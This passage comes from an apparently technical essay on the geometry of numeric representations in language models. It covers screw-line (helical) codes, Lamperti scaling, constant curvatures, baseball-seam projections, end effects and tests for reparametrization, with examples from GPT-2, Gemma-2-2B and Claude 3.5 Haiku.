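Scaling also produces dilation. Suppose a feature responds whenever the similarity to its preferred count is at least 0.9. A feature that prefers 20 then responds to counts from 17 to 24, and one that prefers 100 responds to counts from 81 to 123.

Probabilists call this step Lamperti's transformation. It works for every power-law curve with F(t) = |t|^H, because stretching the parameter multiplies all inner products by the same factor, which cancels when we divide by the lengths. With r = |log t − log s|, the similarity is

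cosh(Hr) − ½(2 sinh(r/2))^(2H).

Other processes become invariant in the same way. *Brownian Motion* gives an example in which the correlation between times s and t, after scaling to unit variance, is [4st/(s + t)²]^¼, which equals 1/√cosh(½(log t − log s)). This kernel has no corner at zero, so its curve is smooth, whereas the scaled Wiener spiral is rough.

The calculation shows what normalising an accumulated count could do, but not that any model does it. Layer normalisation rescales the whole activation vector, of which the count is only a small part. Claude 3.5 Haiku also doesn't seem to build its count by adding a new direction for each character.

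For whole numbers, replacing n with log n can make at most part of the code a screw line. The circle with period 10 that Kantamneni and Tegmark found is a screw line in n but not in log n, because each turn covers a shorter interval of log n than the one before. If a code combines this circle with a logarithmic part in perpendicular directions, each part is a screw line in its own variable, but the whole code is not a screw line in n or in log n.

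### Constant curvatures

A smooth screw line has constant speed, so for a smooth curve φ can only work if it is proportional to the length along the curve. In finitely many dimensions, such a φ makes the curve a screw line exactly when all the curve's curvatures are constant.

To define the curvatures, let e₁ be the unit vector in the direction of travel. The first curvature, κ₁, is the rate at which e₁ turns per unit of length, and e₂ is the direction towards which it turns. The second, κ₂, is the rate at which e₂ turns out of the plane of e₁ and e₂, towards e₃, and so on. A curve that needs n dimensions has n − 1 curvatures, and

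e₁′ = κ₁e₂, e_k′ = −κ_{k−1}e_{k−1} + κ_k e_{k+1}, e_n′ = −κ_{n−1}e_{n−1}.

On a screw line, the sliding motion carries these directions at one point to those at any other. Rigid motions preserve curvatures, so the curvatures are the same everywhere. Conversely, if the curvatures are constant, the equations have constant coefficients, so moving a given length along the curve turns the directions by the same rotation wherever the move starts. A chord is the sum of the small steps between its ends, so moving both ends by that length rotates the chord in the same way and preserves its length. Kreyssig introduces screw lines as a kind of generalisation of curves with constant curvatures.

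The helix (cos t, sin t, t) has κ₁ = κ₂ = ½ everywhere. On the ellipse (2 cos t, sin t), κ₁ varies between ¼ and 2, so the ellipse is not a screw line under any parametrization.

### The baseball seam

Three-dimensional plots of codes for colours, dates and years often look like the seam of a baseball. Gurnee and colleagues' simulation of attracting and repelling points gives the same shape on an ordinary sphere. One such seam is

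(3 cos t + cos 3t, 3 sin t − sin 3t, 2√3 sin 2t),

which lies on a sphere of radius 4. Its curvature is 0.25 at t = 0 and 0.42 at t = π/4, which confirms that it is not a screw line.

But the seam can be the shadow of a screw line in more dimensions. Take two circles in perpendicular planes,

(A cos t, A sin t, B cos 2t, B sin 2t),

and leave out the third coordinate. The result is the saddle-shaped loop already seen for the months, which looks much like a seam. It does not lie exactly on a sphere, but if B is half of A, the distance from the centre varies by only 12 per cent. The exact seam above is also a shadow, of a six-dimensional screw line with frequencies 1, 2 and 3. Each of its first two coordinates combines one coordinate of the circle with frequency 1 and one of the circle with frequency 3.

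The fourth principal component can help tell a shadow from a true seam. If the code consists of the two circles above and the data cover a whole cycle, the fourth component should be as large as the third. A code that really lies on an ordinary sphere has no fourth component. In the word embeddings of Storan and colleagues, the months' half-yearly loop is nearly circular, which suggests a shadow. For colours and dates, Modell and colleagues plotted three components of 3,072-dimensional vectors and found clear structure in further components, so those seams could be shadows too.

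### Zero and the ends of the range

Gurnee and colleagues joined the ends of the curve in their simulation to avoid end effects. A real line of text has a first and a last character, and these ends can distort the measured code.

Discarding the smaller principal components makes an exact screw arc look compressed at both ends, as in the earlier example with periods of 300 and 150. True dilation compresses only the high end, so checking the low end can help distinguish the two. High counts also occur less often in the data, which makes their averages noisier. In Gurnee and colleagues' text, counts up to about 10 occur at all 28 line widths, but counts above 145 occur only at the largest width.

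Zero has no logarithm, and the Wiener spiral starts at a point of length zero, which cannot be scaled to length 1. Replacing log n with log(n + c) gives zero a position, but one then has to choose the constant c.

Models may not represent zero as a point on the scale. For bracket depth in Gemma-2-2B, Bassi and Tomar found that the average vectors for depths 2 to 10 point in almost the same direction, while the vector for depth 0 points in a different one. The first principal component accounts for more than 90 per cent of the variation at the middle and later layers, but it may mostly separate zero from the other depths. Four features were among the most informative for several of the quantities they studied. All four respond mainly to zero, and Bassi and Tomar describe them as marking the beginning of a structure. It therefore makes sense to leave out zero when testing a code for translation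 symmetry.

### How much freedom the parameter gives

An ordered code with only a handful of values can usually pass as a screw line if φ and F are unrestricted.

It is much weaker when there are many closely spaced values. For example, 150 counts have 11,175 pairwise distances. If the code is smooth and neighbouring counts are close together, the 149 distances between neighbours determine φ up to scale. The other 11,026 distances must then all lie on one curve when plotted against the difference in φ. Noise lengthens every small step, but using independent halves of the data can correct for this. This test is also more practical than measuring curvatures, which in six dimensions would require sixth derivatives of noisy data.

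Rough curves can restrict φ just as tightly. If chords over non-overlapping intervals are perpendicular, φ must be the squared distance from the curve's starting point, as in Johnson's theorem on crinkled arcs.

Statisticians routinely estimate such changes of variable. In *Time-warping estimation via stationarity-based learning of the de-warped signal* (2026), the observed signal is y(t) = x(γ(t)), where x is stationary and γ is an unknown increasing function. The method estimates γ by finding the warp that, when undone, leaves a stationary signal. *Estimation of Space Deformation Model for Non-stationary Random Functions* (2014) does the same for maps, stretching regions where nearby values are weakly correlated and shrinking those where they are strongly correlated.

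Such a function doesn't always exist. Let D(s, t) be the squared distance between the codes for s and t. If it depends only on φ(t) − φ(s), then differentiating gives

−(∂D/∂s)/(∂D/∂t) = φ′(s)/φ′(t)

wherever ∂D/∂t is not zero. The left side is measurable, and for most curves it does not split into a function of s divided by the same function of t.

Whether a flexible φ can account for the extra gaps at 10 and 100 depends on their direction. Adding a fixed amount to the distance between any two numbers on opposite sides of 10 is the same as leaving a gap at 10 on a straight number line, so a φ that jumps at 10 accounts for it. But if the numbers from 10 upwards are shifted perpendicular to the line, the code becomes two parallel lines. No φ can make that a screw line, because a screw line that is straight over one stretch is straight everywhere. Cacioli's rank correlations don't distinguish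 these two cases.

Modell and colleagues' logarithmic scale for years in GPT-2, log(2019 − year), has also passed a direct test. Besides measuring lengths along the curve, they compared the cosine similarity of each pair of years with the pair's difference on this scale. Chatterjee's correlation coefficient, which is 1 when one quantity is an exact function of another, was 0.84. They chose the scale only after plain differences had failed, so a successful prediction for another model would be stronger evidence. If the relevant date is a model's release, the step from 1998 to 1999 should be 4.8 times as long as the step from 1900 to 1901 in a model from 2024, compared with 5.8 times in GPT-2.
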